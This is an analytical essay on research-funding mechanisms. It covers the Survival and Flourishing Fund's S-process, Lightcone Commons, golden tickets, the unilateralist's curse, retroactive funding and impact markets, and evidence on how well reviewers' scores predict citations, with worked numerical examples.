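Suppose three recommenders have $100,000 each and four applicants can each use $100,000. The table shows how much each recommender values every dollar up to that amount.

| Applicant | Anna | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7.7 |
| Q | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.7 |
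| R | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Z | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |

A funder using the averages would support P, Q and R. If Anna, Ben and Chloe each allocate $50,000 per turn, Anna gives her money to Z on both turns, while Ben and Chloe fill P's budget first and then Q's. This process funds P, Q and Z. It preserves the strength of Anna's opinion, but R, which everyone moderately likes, goes unfunded.

Results from real rounds show a similar pattern. Since 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund has included a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated judge whose curves are the average of everyone else's. In the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), 57 of the 88 listed grants include no money from this judge. The human recommenders worked in three groups, called tracks, and 30 grants got all their money from a single track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI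 safety organisation, received $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 came from the three people on the Freedom Track. FAR.AI had broader but weaker support, and the simulated judge supplied $676,000 of its $919,000.

These figures don't show what averaging alone would have funded. The simulated judge controlled only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million, and it may have skipped applicants whom others had already funded.

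Larks, a past participant, points out that one enthusiastic evaluator is enough to get an application funded, unless the others can change that person's mind. If they can't, they can only object in public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) marks a $119,000 recommendation for the Charter Cities Institute with two asterisks, meaning that two or more recommenders wanted to disown it. All of the money came from the Freedom Track.

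Lightcone Commons opens the same basic process to many funders. Habryka (2026) planned a first round of about $20 million. Funders can choose projects themselves or entrust money to evaluators. When two funders support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder has $3 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would give it up to $150,000. The larger funder pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

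The S-process works well only if the curves express what the recommenders believe. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), one of that year's recommenders reports that a colleague's curves initially assigned no value to money beyond $1.7 million for any applicant. The colleague revised them after an objection. A commenter who may have been that colleague said the curves made more sense in context, but agreed with the rest of the criticism.

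The round had about 200 applications and an official time commitment of 30 hours per recommender, or nine minutes per application. The company that runs the round replied that recommenders had to skim every application but form opinions on only 50. That would still allow at most 36 minutes for each of the 50. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he has consistently spent more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times more.

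Lack of time can make judges less independent. The 2026 critic says recommenders often worked from AI summaries of the applications. If a summary omits an important point, everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake. Broomell and Budescu's model would predict a similar result for judges who use the same cues. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip applications outside their expertise, which should leave them more time to read the others.

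### Golden tickets

A golden ticket scheme keeps the ordinary panel but lets each reviewer fund one proposal per round that the rest of the panel would reject. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has given reviewers in its Villum Experiment programme this option since 2017. The technology directorate of the US National Science Foundation described a similar scheme in 2023, and the agency's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposes trials.

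Suppose four reviewers give one proposal scores of 9, 4, 4 and 3, and give a second proposal 5, 5, 5 and 5. Both average 5, so a ranking treats them as equal, and a draw gives them the same chance if both qualify. A ticket lets the reviewer who gave the 9 act on that opinion. A rule that favoured disagreement would also favour a proposal with scores of 1, 6, 6 and 7, which have the same average and spread as the first set but reflect one strong opponent instead of one strong supporter.

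Funding panels often produce this kind of split. Wang found that 53 of the 239 unfunded proposals (22%) in four sections of a Swiss National Science Foundation call had at least one vote above the funding boundary. Earlier studies that Wang cites suggest why a lone supporter might be right. Evaluators mark down work that is far from their own, and one reviewer's negative information has a disproportionate effect on group evaluations.

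A very high score can also be a mistake. If four reviewers make independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score overstates the proposal's merit by about one point on average. Limiting each reviewer to one ticket encourages them to save it for a proposal they feel strongly about, but they can still be wrong. Wang's own test, which used later citations of rejected conference papers, favoured funding the runners-up in the ordinary ranking.

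Some evidence for individual discretion comes from ARPA-E, an American energy research agency whose programme directors choose projects without a panel. They tend to prefer proposals that divide reviewers, and Goldstein and Kearney found no significant loss in short-term performance in a 2024 study. The directors could read the reviews and weigh the reasons for disagreement, so their record doesn't show that a reviewer's enthusiasm is reliable on its own.

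### The unilateralist's curse

Each of these mechanisms lets a minority fund a project that the majority would reject, which is dangerous when the majority is right. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides, so a harmful project can be funded if just one funder misjudges it. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose each of fifteen funders has a 5% chance of wrongly backing a given harmful project, and they judge independently. The chance that all fifteen refuse is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so the chance that at least one backs it is about 54%. The same effect helps good projects. If each funder has a 60% chance of missing a good project, the chance that all fifteen miss it is 0.6¹⁵, or about 0.05%.

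| Independent funders | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% |
| 5 | 23% | 8% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 15 | 54% | 0.05% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few funders, while the risk of funding a harmful project keeps growing. An additional funder changes the outcome only if all the earlier ones refuse. The fifth funds a good project they refused 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 5.2% of the time and a harmful one 0.95⁴ × 0.05 = 4.1% of the time. For the sixth, the figures are 3.1% and 3.9%. If good and harmful projects were equally common and had equally large effects, the best number of funders would be five. If harmful projects were a tenth as common, it would be ten.

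Lewars takes the curse seriously, especially in AI safety, where someone could easily fund harmful work by accident. He sees it as a reason to have a handful of large, professional funders, and says there is probably enough money for fewer than fifteen peers of Coefficient Giving. On the figures above, that many funders would still leave a substantial risk.

His better reply is that funders can compare their assessments. The paper that introduced the curse recommends sharing information and giving weight to what others would do. It doesn't recommend letting one person decide. A lone funder can also back a harmful project, with no peer to dissuade it.

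Comparing notes can bring back shared error if it leads funders to adopt one another's opinions. A more limited step would be to require two of the fifteen funders to support a project. This would reduce the harmful project's chance of funding from 54% to 17%, and the good project would still get money more than 99% of the time. But some good projects are so unusual that each funder has only a 5% chance of backing them. The rule would reduce their chances from 54% to 17% too, and these may be the projects that most need independent judges.

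A veto on projects expected to do harm, which can also be added to a lottery, could avoid much of this problem. The Future Fund's screening of regrants had this advantage. If a common screen caught four out of five harmful projects, the 54% risk would fall to about 11%. Lightcone Commons gives funders and evaluators no way to block one another's grants, although Habryka may decline to process a grant through its legal entities. Its evaluators must therefore rely mainly on persuasion to stop a harmful project.

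### Hiring from the same pool

New funders may also hire people who think like the old ones. Suppose that all fifteen funders share one verdict half of the time and judge independently the other half. Compared with full independence, the chance that a harmful project gets money falls from 54% to about 29%, while the chance that everyone misses a good one rises from 0.05% to 30%. Shared judgment reduces both the danger and the benefit of having many funders, so the objection that new funders will think alike weakens the objection that one of them will fund something harmful.

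The first evaluators for Lightcone Commons give some grounds for this worry. The seven whom Habryka listed as confirmed for the first round include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. Soares and Mowshowitz were also recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. Habryka, also an evaluator, has helped distribute money through that fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightspeed Grants. Experienced evaluators are useful, and these seven may disagree a good deal, but they are not an entirely new set of judges.

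Lewars answers that there are plenty of capable people outside effective altruism, including about 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. Those workers could help new funders in global health, but few are likely to know enough about machine learning to judge technical alignment proposals. Academic researchers in neighbouring fields would be more promising judges, though they would need time to learn the subject.

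Judges with different views also need money to direct if they are to change what gets funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund created its Fairness and Freedom Tracks with three recommenders each, and in 2025 it expected each track to recommend $2 million to $4 million. The Fairness Track ended up with $1.8 million and the Freedom Track with $13.99 million. Jaan Tallinn, the funder, decided how far to defer to each recommender, so his judgment affected the whole round even though he had invited people with different views. Funders can also influence evaluators on Lightcone Commons, who earn 2% of the money they direct and so have a financial reason to hold opinions that funders find convincing.

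## The case for paying after the results are in

Funders who use lotteries or independent judges choose projects before the work begins. Retroactive funding still requires someone to judge each project, but that person can assess the results instead of predicting them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a system of this kind in 2014. According to the EA Forum's *Certificate of impact*, people who complete a project with a positive social impact can sell a certificate for it. The buyer may claim credit for the impact, and the sellers must acknowledge the sale. Supporters argue that this pays people for results instead of effort, which gives them a better reason to do the project well.

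In July 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Optimism, an organisation that builds on Ethereum, proposed a "Results Oracle", a body that would commit in advance to rewarding projects that turned out to be valuable. Matuschak, in *Retroactive public goods funding*, compares the reward to a start-up's exit, the sale that repays its early investors. Nobody buys a successful charity or a piece of free software in this way, so the Results Oracle would act as the buyer. Such a buyer is called a retro funder.

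### How much hindsight settles

Both proposals assume that results are easier to judge than plans. Optimism, in *How Retro Funding Works*, bases its programme on the idea that people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what might be useful. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Impact Markets*, gives penicillin as an obvious success and flying cars as an obvious failure.

Most research is harder to judge than penicillin. A reviewer of a proposal has to guess whether the team will manage the work and whether the findings will matter. Once the work is complete, the retro funder can see what the team did and found, but may still have to guess how much the findings matter. Reviewers who share assumptions can easily make the same mistake about that, whether the work is finished or not. In Sempere's exercise, the researchers were still very unsure of the value of grants made about four years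 earlier.

Ethereum's funders have had similar trouble. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, accepts that looking back reduces uncertainty. But it says that after four of Optimism's rounds, it is still fundamentally difficult to measure a project's effect, work out what caused it and compare it with the effect of a different kind of project.

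### Prizes, retroactive funding and impact markets

With a prize, the funder usually announces what it wants, and people compete to provide it. In plain retroactive funding, the funder looks back over work that people chose for themselves and pays for what it values. Alexander thinks the difference is small in practice because, without investors, either arrangement mostly encourages people to do cheap things that they might have done anyway.

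In an impact market, investors pay for the work at the start by buying impact certificates. The funder no longer has to predict which projects will succeed. The investors do that instead, and they risk their own money.

A charity can sell a token without creating an impact market. In May 2021 Noora Health, which trains mothers of newborn babies in South Asia, auctioned a digital token, and the investor Paul Graham won with a bid worth $5.23 million. His payment was closer to an ordinary donation than to retroactive funding. As the EA Forum page points out, the bidders were paying for the prospect of future impact, whereas a retro funder buys impact that has already happened.

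### The life of a certificate

When a project's founders issue a certificate, they have to be clear about what they are selling. Gitcoin's *Hypercerts* describes a digital format that records the work and its intended effects, the period each covers, the contributors, and the rights that come with ownership. Without such a record, a researcher could sell one certificate for a paper and another for the experiments in it. The technology company Protocol Labs thinks retroactive funding can work well only if there is some way to assign impact to the people who created it.

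Founders may not want to sell all of the credit. Alexander points out that if a biologist invents a malaria drug, no certificate can transfer the reputation that might earn the biologist a professorship at Harvard. People would also be angry if a billionaire claimed to have built a water pump that a Kenyan teenager made for a village. One solution is to sell only the credit for funding the project and let the team keep the credit for doing it.

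The founders then sell shares in the certificate to raise money. Under the rules in Manifund's *Impact certificates*, each investor offers a sum of money and states a valuation for the whole project. Manifund accepts bids from the highest valuation down until they cover all the shares, and every successful bidder pays the price set by the lowest accepted bid.

In one of Manifund's examples, a team needs at least $5,000 to build a model for forecasting pandemics. Investors bid $1,000 at a valuation of $10,000, $3,000 at $8,000, $2,000 at $6,000 and $3,000 at $5,000. The first three bids total $6,000, which is enough to buy the whole certificate at a valuation of $6,000. The team gets that money, and the investor who bid $3,000 at $8,000 owns half the certificate.

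If the bids fall short of the minimum, nobody pays. Alexander favours this kind of rule because a partly funded project may be useless. Without the rule, an investor could put $400,000 into a malaria project that needs a $500,000 medicine factory and get nothing because nobody else contributed.

While the team works, investors can trade their shares, and the price should move with news of the project. When the work is complete, the retro funder decides what it was worth. The funder could pay what it would have paid in advance had it known the outcome, but investors would find that amount hard to predict. One of Alexander's reviewers suggested that funders publish the prices they would have paid for a long list of past grants. A fixed tariff, such as $1,000 for each life saved, would be clearer still, but it suits only results that people can count, and it tempts founders to do the least that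 qualifies.

The retro funder then buys the certificate from whoever holds it. If the funder values the forecasting model at $18,000, an investor who paid $3,000 for half the shares receives $9,000. On Manifund, for legal reasons, the investor can only donate the $6,000 profit to charity. In a variant from the 2021 proposal, the funder makes a standing offer for the shares. Investors who expect the funder to raise its offer will pay more than the current price, so the market price becomes a forecast of the funder's opinion.

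Finally, the retro funder can retire the certificate by giving up the right to resell it. If it keeps that right, other funders may buy the certificate later, and investors can bet on the opinions of buyers who haven't yet appeared.

### Pricing an unpopular project

An impact market lets an investor fund a project that a committee has rejected. Suppose a research project costs $50,000 and its success would be worth $300,000 to a retroactive funder. A committee gives it a 5% chance of success, which makes it worth only $15,000 on average, and turns it down. An investor who knows the technique better thinks the chance is 30%, which makes the project worth $90,000 on average, more than it costs.

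The investor also has to allow for the retro funder's verdict and for the wait. The whole certificate is worth

chance of success × chance that the funder pays for a success × payment ÷ (1 + annual return)^years

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the funder will pay for a success, and the investor wants a return of 10% a year for waiting two years. The certificate is then worth 0.3 × 0.7 × $300,000 / 1.1² = $63,000 / 1.21, or about $52,000. The investor can buy it for $50,000 and expect slightly more than a 10% annual return, so the project goes ahead.

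If the retroactive funder dislikes the approach and has only a 30% chance of paying for a success, the certificate is worth about $22,000 and the project does not go ahead. The funder's prejudice stops the project even though nobody asked the funder for a forecast.

| Chance that the funder pays for a success | Wait | Value of the certificate | Chance of success needed to justify $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
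| 100% | 2 years | $74,000 | 20% |
| 70% | 2 years | $52,000 | 29% |
| 70% | 3 years | $47,000 | 32% |
| 30% | 2 years | $22,000 | 67% |

Investors make money by predicting the retro funder's verdict, so their dissent helps only if results can change the funder's mind. How often that happens depends partly on how clear the results are, and Bayes' rule gives a way to estimate it. After seeing a result, a person's odds that a technique works should equal their earlier odds multiplied by how many times more likely the result is if the technique works than if it doesn't.

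| How many times likelier the result is if the technique works | Investor who began at 30% | Funder who began at 5% | Funder who began at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56% | 14% | 3% |
| 20 | 90% | 51% | 17% |
| 400 | 99% | 95% | 80% |

The sceptical funders will still have doubts after a suggestive result, and given their initial beliefs, they would be reasoning correctly. Only a very clear result would bring them close to the investor's view. Success may not persuade a funder at all if it thinks the research would be unimportant even if it worked.

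Having more than one retro funder would help. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of paying the full $300,000 for a success, and they decide independently. With three funders, the chance that at least one pays is 66%, and the certificate is worth about $49,000, just short of the cost. With four, it is worth about $57,000 and the project goes ahead. But if the four share one verdict half of the time, the value falls to about $39,000, so a group of retro funders, like a panel of reviewers, is less useful when its members think alike.

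Alexander would ideally like many retro funders, and warns that relying on one exposes investors to changes unrelated to a project's merits. A new chief executive might buy a third fewer projects, or the organisation might lose interest in tropical diseases. He also suspects that funders in effective altruism have such similar values and cooperate so readily that investors would feel they were facing a cartel.

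### Projects that everyone expects to do harm

Investors in a certificate can lose only what they paid for it. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, argue that this makes impact markets dangerous. A certificate is worth nothing whether its project caused a disaster or had no effect, so an investor who cares only about profit has no reason to distinguish between the two.

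Suppose a project has an equal chance of doing $1 million of good or $3 million of harm. Its expected social value is 0.5 × $1 million − 0.5 × $3 million, or −$1 million. If a retro funder will pay $1 million for the good outcome, the certificate is worth 0.5 × $1 million = $500,000 to an investor, before discounting for delay or doubts about the funder. It would still be worth $500,000 if the possible harm were $3 billion.

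Investors could therefore profit from a project that everyone, including them, expected to do harm. This is worse than the ordinary unilateralist's curse, in which at least one funder must mistakenly believe the project is good. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worry most about work on catastrophic risks, where a project can easily do damage by accident. Their examples include dangerous experiments in machine learning or virology, and work that intensifies competition between AI companies.

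A commenter on the post asked how this differs from investing in start-ups, whose owners also have limited liability. One answer was that a bad business usually stops growing and the people it harms can sue, whereas some charitable projects could do lasting damage without ever growing. Limited liability is also useful because it encourages people to try new things. The argument against impact markets therefore depends on how common irreversible harm is in a particular field.

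Ofer suggested comparing an impact market with other uses of the same money. A funder that pledges $10 million to buy certificates in five years gives up $10 million of projects that it would have chosen itself and expected to do good. In exchange, it gets projects that had some chance of looking good afterwards. Ofer tentatively expected the funder to lose by this, because the new projects would be ones that no ordinary funder had wanted. But that is also true of projects that funders reject because of a shared error. An impact market can get those projects funded, though the market price doesn't show whether funders rejected a project in error or were right to fear it.

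### Keeping harmful projects off the market

One reply is that retro funders should consider how a project looked at the outset. Under a rule that Ofer and Cotton-Barratt discuss, a funder would value a project at either its outcome or its expected value before the work began, whichever was lower. The project in the example had an expected value of −$1 million, so its certificate would earn nothing even if the project succeeded, and investors would stay away.

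But applied literally, this rule would also destroy the market for harmless long shots. The $50,000 project had a 30% chance of producing $300,000 of value, so its expected value was $90,000. If the funder pays no more than $90,000 for a success, the certificate is worth only about $16,000. If the funder uses the committee's 5% estimate instead, the limit is $15,000 and the certificate is worth about $2,600.

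A better version would pay the full value of a success if the expected value at the outset was positive, and nothing otherwise. The retro funder would still have to estimate the original odds after learning the outcome, and hindsight tends to make a success look more likely than it was. The project in the example needed a chance of success above 75% to have a positive expected value, so a funder who remembers its 50% chance as 80% would approve the payment.

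The funder would also be making the kind of forecast that retroactive funding was supposed to avoid. If it gives an unfamiliar technique only a 5% chance of working, even a modest risk of harm will seem to outweigh the benefits. This prejudice would affect the rule less if the funder asked only whether the project had risked serious harm. Alexander thinks spotting possible bad effects is somewhat easier than predicting success.

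Even a careful retro funder can't protect the market alone. A certificate's price depends on the most that any future buyer will pay, and some buyers will simply pay for results they like. If one careless funder will pay $1 million for a lucky success, ten careful funders who refuse to buy will hardly affect the price. Each new retro funder therefore gives unpopular projects another chance, but may also be the careless one.

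Another reply is to screen certificates before anyone can buy them. Denis Drescher and two colleagues, who were running a small impact market in 2022, answered the post by pointing out that they controlled the market, an ordinary website, and could hide a certificate or shut the site down. They planned to focus on written work such as articles and papers. They also argued that long-running prize contests create similar incentives without routinely causing catastrophes.

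Screening reduces the danger more reliably than an appeal to retro funders, because it blocks funding before the work starts. It also brings back a central judge, but one with a narrower task than a grant committee's. The screeners could reject a project for the harm it might do without considering its chances of success, as they could in a lottery. They would have to be good at this, since any harmful project they missed could still raise money.

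One commenter predicted that traders would move to whichever exchange had the fewest safeguards. Another replied that charities would not adopt an exchange without safeguards, so traders there would find no final buyers for their certificates. That holds only as long as every retro funder is responsible. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were especially concerned about decentralised markets, which nobody can shut down.

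Excluding risky fields altogether would require much less judgment about individual projects. One participant in the discussion was more comfortable with markets for activities that people repeat and expand, such as services that can shut down if they go badly. Excluding risky fields would remove most of the danger, but it would also exclude much of the work on catastrophic risks, including a good deal of AI safety. The benefits would go to fields whose funders may already have better evidence about what works.

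Commenters on Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's post also looked for ways to make investors bear some of the harm. Short selling, which is a bet that a price will fall, would not do this. If a harmful project's certificate has a 10% chance of earning $1 million, the certificate is worth about $100,000, and anyone who bets on a lower price should expect to lose money.

A deposit works better. If the project with equal chances of good and harm costs $200,000, its investors expect a profit of $300,000. Requiring them to put down a further $600,000, which they would lose if the project did harm, would add an expected loss of $300,000 and cancel that profit. Few small investors could put up that much, and a deposit large enough to cover the harm would be $3 million.

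Compulsory insurance would spread the cost. A fair premium against a 50% chance of $3 million in damage is $1.5 million, three times what the certificate is worth, so the project would not go ahead. The premium for a harmless project would be almost nothing. But somebody trustworthy would have to decide how much harm each project had done, and no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that launching impact markets in 2022 would probably do more harm than good. They noted that the same problem applies to the people who set up such markets, since founders who could later sell certificates in a successful market would profit from its benefits without paying for its harms. Their post therefore recommends that funders support this work only in advance. Screening certificates for serious harm when they are issued seems the most practical of the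 safeguards, though its main weakness is that it works only on the market that adopts it.

### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

A retroactive funder can also waste money on harmless projects. It can tell that a team produced something valuable, but not whether the team would have done so without the prospect of payment. dwddao and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of Ethereum's programmes.

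If a funder pays $300,000 for each success and 60% of the successes would have happened anyway, each additional success costs it $300,000 / 0.4 = $750,000. The problem is worst at the beginning, because nobody does work in response to a payment they don't expect. The first awards are therefore useful mainly as a promise of later ones. Alexander accepts that a funder who builds a market through a series of surprise prizes will have to give many of them to projects that didn't need the money.

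The funder could reduce its payments to allow for this, but the reduction would hurt the wrong people. If it halved all its payments, the certificate for the $50,000 project would be worth about $26,000, and the project would never start. A university laboratory that already had a grant for similar work would carry on and collect the smaller payment as a bonus.

An early sale of certificates is weak evidence of need. The founders did raise money from people who expected a return, but founders with a secure budget can sell certificates too. The funder could ask to see a project's other income and pay less if another funder had already covered the cost.

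Similar waste occurs when everyone can see that a project is good. In Alexander's example, a project costs $1 million and will produce $5 million of benefits. The first investors buy the shares for $100 each and immediately resell them for nearly $500. They have contributed no information, yet a retro funder that could have supported the project for $1 million pays almost $5 million. An auction would send the gain to the founders instead. Alexander can't decide whether that is better, because it would attract talented people to charitable work but could also make the work much more expensive.

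Investors profit by choosing projects better than the funder does. In another of Alexander's examples, each project costs $1 million and a quarter of the funder's picks succeed, so the funder spends $4 million per success. An investor who is right half the time spends $2 million. At any price per success between those two amounts, both of them gain. An impact market is therefore most useful for projects that the funder judges poorly, and a funder that is confident about a project can give it a grant instead.

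### Researchers who cannot wait

In the pricing example, payment comes two years after the project needs its $50,000. With plain retroactive funding, the researchers would have to find the money themselves and accept a 79% chance of never getting it back. Researchers without savings or a tolerant employer couldn't take that risk, however good their ideas, so the scheme would select partly for wealth.

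Retroactive payments can keep an established project going, because a reward for last year's work can fund next year's. Optimism warned in *RetroPGF2* that projects which stay neutral by refusing payment from users could run out of cash and close. Retroactive payments do nothing for a researcher who has not yet produced any work to reward.

Impact markets are supposed to fill this gap, and Optimism expects its rewards to make early investment possible. Investors can spread the risk over many projects, but it remains high. An investor who bought certificates in twenty independent projects like the one in the example would spend $1 million and receive $1.26 million on average. The investor would still have a 37% chance of losing money, which would happen if fewer than four of the projects earned a payment.

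The size of the reward may also be uncertain. If a retro funder sets aside $1 million and investors put $10 million into competing projects, the investors will recover a tenth of their money on average. Alexander considers capping total investment at the size of the fund, which would let investors break even on average but restrict the number of projects.

Few people are likely to invest on these terms for profit alone. According to a lawyer Alexander consulted, certificates count as unregistered securities in the United States, so a market would probably have to limit sales to accredited investors, roughly those who earn more than $200,000 a year. Investors on Manifund can't keep their profits, so they are closer to donors who hope to give the same money twice. They may also come from the same circles as the grantmakers whose judgment they are meant to correct.

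A funder could cover part of a project's cost with a grant and then pay a reward for results. If the $50,000 project received $30,000 at the start, investors would need to supply only $20,000. They could do so even if the retro funder was hostile to the approach, because the certificate would still be worth about $22,000. But somebody would have to choose which projects got the $30,000, and a committee that gave this one a 5% chance would probably refuse. A different funder could make the grant, or a lottery could award it.

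## Whether reviewers' scores can separate the proposals in the draw

A draw ignores differences in score between the proposals that enter it. This discards useful information if the differences reflect quality, but if they are mostly noise, a ranking is already a lottery, as Fang and Casadevall argue. Supporters of lotteries and of ranking disagree mainly about which is true, and data can partly settle the question.

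### How repeatable the scores are

The Australian resampling study that Avin cites, *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011), is standard evidence for noise. Of the 620 proposals that the Australian council had funded, 59% fell below the funding line in some resamples, and 423 proposals that it had rejected sometimes rose above the line.

A single unlucky resample removed a proposal from the "always funded" group, which makes the results look somewhat more random than they were. But panel members listen to the same one or two colleagues present each proposal, so their scores are not independent, and Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to differ more than their resamples did. Wang describes an experiment in which two randomly composed panels scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the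 simple averages of their members' earlier scores. In another experiment, discussion raised agreement within each panel but lowered it between panels.

These studies measure whether a panel would reach the same decision again, not whether the decision is right. If every member shared a prejudice, the resampled panels would keep producing the same ranking, and it would be classed as reliable.

### How well the scores predict results

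To test accuracy, researchers usually compare the scores of funded grants with the citations their papers receive. Lauer, Danthi and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, did this for 6,873 grants from the US heart, lung and blood institute. They tested how well scores predicted which grants produced a paper among the 10% most cited for its topic and year, and found an area under the curve of 0.52. This means that, given one grant that produced such a paper and one that did not, the successful grant had the better score about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Better-scored grants also received larger budgets, and scores had no association with the number of top papers per million dollars.

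Li and Agha's study of a larger set of NIH data, covering more than 130,000 grants made between 1980 and 2008, seemed at first to contradict this. According to slides on the study from COSSA (2015), an American social science consortium, among otherwise similar applicants, a score that was one standard deviation better predicted 16% more citations and 8% more publications.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants in that set that had scored in the top 20%, where most funding decisions now fall. In this range, the area under the curve was only 0.54, and scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. Grants in the top 2% stood out from the rest, but 17% of the grants with the best possible score produced no citations.

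Both analyses can be right, because reviewers may tell strong proposals from weak ones without being able to rank the strong ones. But the second result is weaker evidence against ranking than it looks. Fang and colleagues also found that each percentile point of improvement in score went with an average of 9.6 more citations. At that rate, a ten-point improvement would go with 96 more citations, compared with a median of about 128 per grant. Citations vary so much that a score is a poor guide to any single grant, but a difference of that size would be noticeable across thousands of grants. Some of the difference probably reflects the larger budgets. Some may also arise because papers came to attract more citations over the same decades in which funding lines became stricter.

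### Why funded projects mislead

All these studies cover only funded projects. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that such samples cannot show whether peer review works. Both worked at the NIH centre that manages most of the agency's reviews, so they had an interest in the question, but their statistical points are sound.

In an old example from pilot training, scores on a screening test had a correlation of 0.64 with success when all applicants could train. When the school admitted only the top 13%, the correlation among those admitted fell to 0.18. The test was as good as before, but the trainees now differed too little for it to separate them. Grants have the same problem, since 97% of those in Lindner and Nakamura's data had scored in the top 30%.

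The few grants with poor scores are also unusual. The NIH funded fewer than one in 32 applications between the 35th and 40th percentiles, and its staff picked the ones they thought stood out. Staff also negotiate with applicants to fix weaknesses the reviewers found, but the score stays the same. A project with a poor score may therefore do well because it was improved after review, which makes the original score look less informative than it was.

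For a lottery, the narrow range of scores is less of a problem than the selection by staff. A lottery draws among proposals of similar standing, so a funder considering one wants to know how well scores work within that group. In the pilot example, the relevant figure would be 0.18. But if staff have chosen the best of the low scorers, even a comparison within the narrow range understates how well scores work.

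Wang reports that extra money from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act let the heart institute fund 165 grants below its usual funding line, alongside 458 above it. The two groups had about the same citation impact per dollar. This suggests that the exact position of the line mattered little, though the 165 were not a random sample of the proposals below it.

### A test on rejected papers

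Wang avoids the problem by following rejected papers. A rejected grant proposal often leads to nothing measurable, but many rejected papers appear elsewhere and receive citations. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, publishes reviewers' scores for both rejected and accepted papers. Wang used 10,625 rejections from 2017 to 2024, leaving out 2020, when reviewers had only four possible scores.

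Suppose the conference had accepted a few more papers each year, equal to 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the number it did accept. Wang compared four rules for choosing them:

- **Panel mean** takes the rejected papers with the highest average scores.
- **Highest score** takes those with the most favourable single review.
- **Score variance** takes those on which reviewers disagreed most, in either direction.
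- **Minority support** takes those with the largest gap between the highest score and the second highest, after an adjustment for the panel mean and the number of reviewers.

Minority support works like a golden ticket. Before the adjustment, a paper with scores of 9, 4, 4 and 3 has a gap of five points, while one with four scores of 5 has no gap.

The benchmark was a uniform draw from all the rejected papers. Wang counted each paper's citations over about two years and converted the count to a percentile among that year's submissions. The table shows how many percentile points each rule beat the draw by, on average.

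| Rule | 1% extra places | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | 10.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | 9.2 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Score variance | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Minority support | 3.8 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −1.1 |

Ranking by panel mean beat the draw at every budget. At the 10% budget, the 95% interval for its advantage over the draw runs from 4.1 to 8.7 points, and it beat minority support by 7.75 points. Minority support did about as well as the draw at that budget. Wang counts the two as equivalent because the likely difference between them is within five points either way, but Wang chose that margin after seeing preliminary results.

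The success of the highest score doesn't support the golden ticket, because a paper with one very high score usually has a high average too, and the advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average. Wang also paired papers from the same year with the same average and the same number of reviewers. Only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who thought it good enough to accept. Across 698 pairs, their citations differed by only 0.2 percentile points.

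A reviewer with a real golden ticket may know things that the score doesn't capture. Supporters of tickets also hope for rare breakthroughs, which an average can hide. Still, Wang's results are a reason to doubt that a lone high score is worth much by itself.

Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. The panel mean's advantage over the draw at 10% ranged from 5.1 to 9.9 points under three assumptions about how those papers fared, so the missing records probably don't explain the advantage.

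An advantage of 6.6 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. A paper chosen by its panel mean would get more citations than a randomly drawn one roughly 57% of the time. The scores were more predictive here than in the grant studies, but ICLR's reviewers had an easier task because they read finished papers with results, while grant reviewers read plans.

Wang's draw also included papers that every reviewer disliked, which a funder's screen would have removed. Wang did not test a screened draw, but the table allows a rough estimate. Suppose the screen admits only the rejected papers with the best averages, as many as would fill the 10% of extra places. A paper drawn from this group would score 6.6 points above the general draw on average. If half of the group can win, choosing the winners by panel mean gives 7.0 points above it, an advantage of only 0.4 points over drawing them at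 random. The advantage is 1.6 points if one in five can win, and 4.1 if one in ten can.

The estimate for one in ten is especially uncertain because it depends on the small number of papers in the 1% group. But it makes sense that a draw loses little when most entrants are close in quality and a good share of them win, and loses more when a few excellent proposals compete with many decent ones. Fang and Casadevall's lottery, with odds between one in three and one in two, would lose perhaps one percentile point. When a few proposals are much better than the rest, a funder could avoid much of the loss by funding them outright.

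### What citations cannot reveal

The people who review papers in a field are largely the people who later cite them. In the earlier example, reviewers slightly prefer approach A to approach B although the two are equally good. If colleagues share this preference, they will cite papers on A more often. Proposals chosen by panel mean will then lead to more citations than proposals chosen by a draw, and the preference will look like good judgment.

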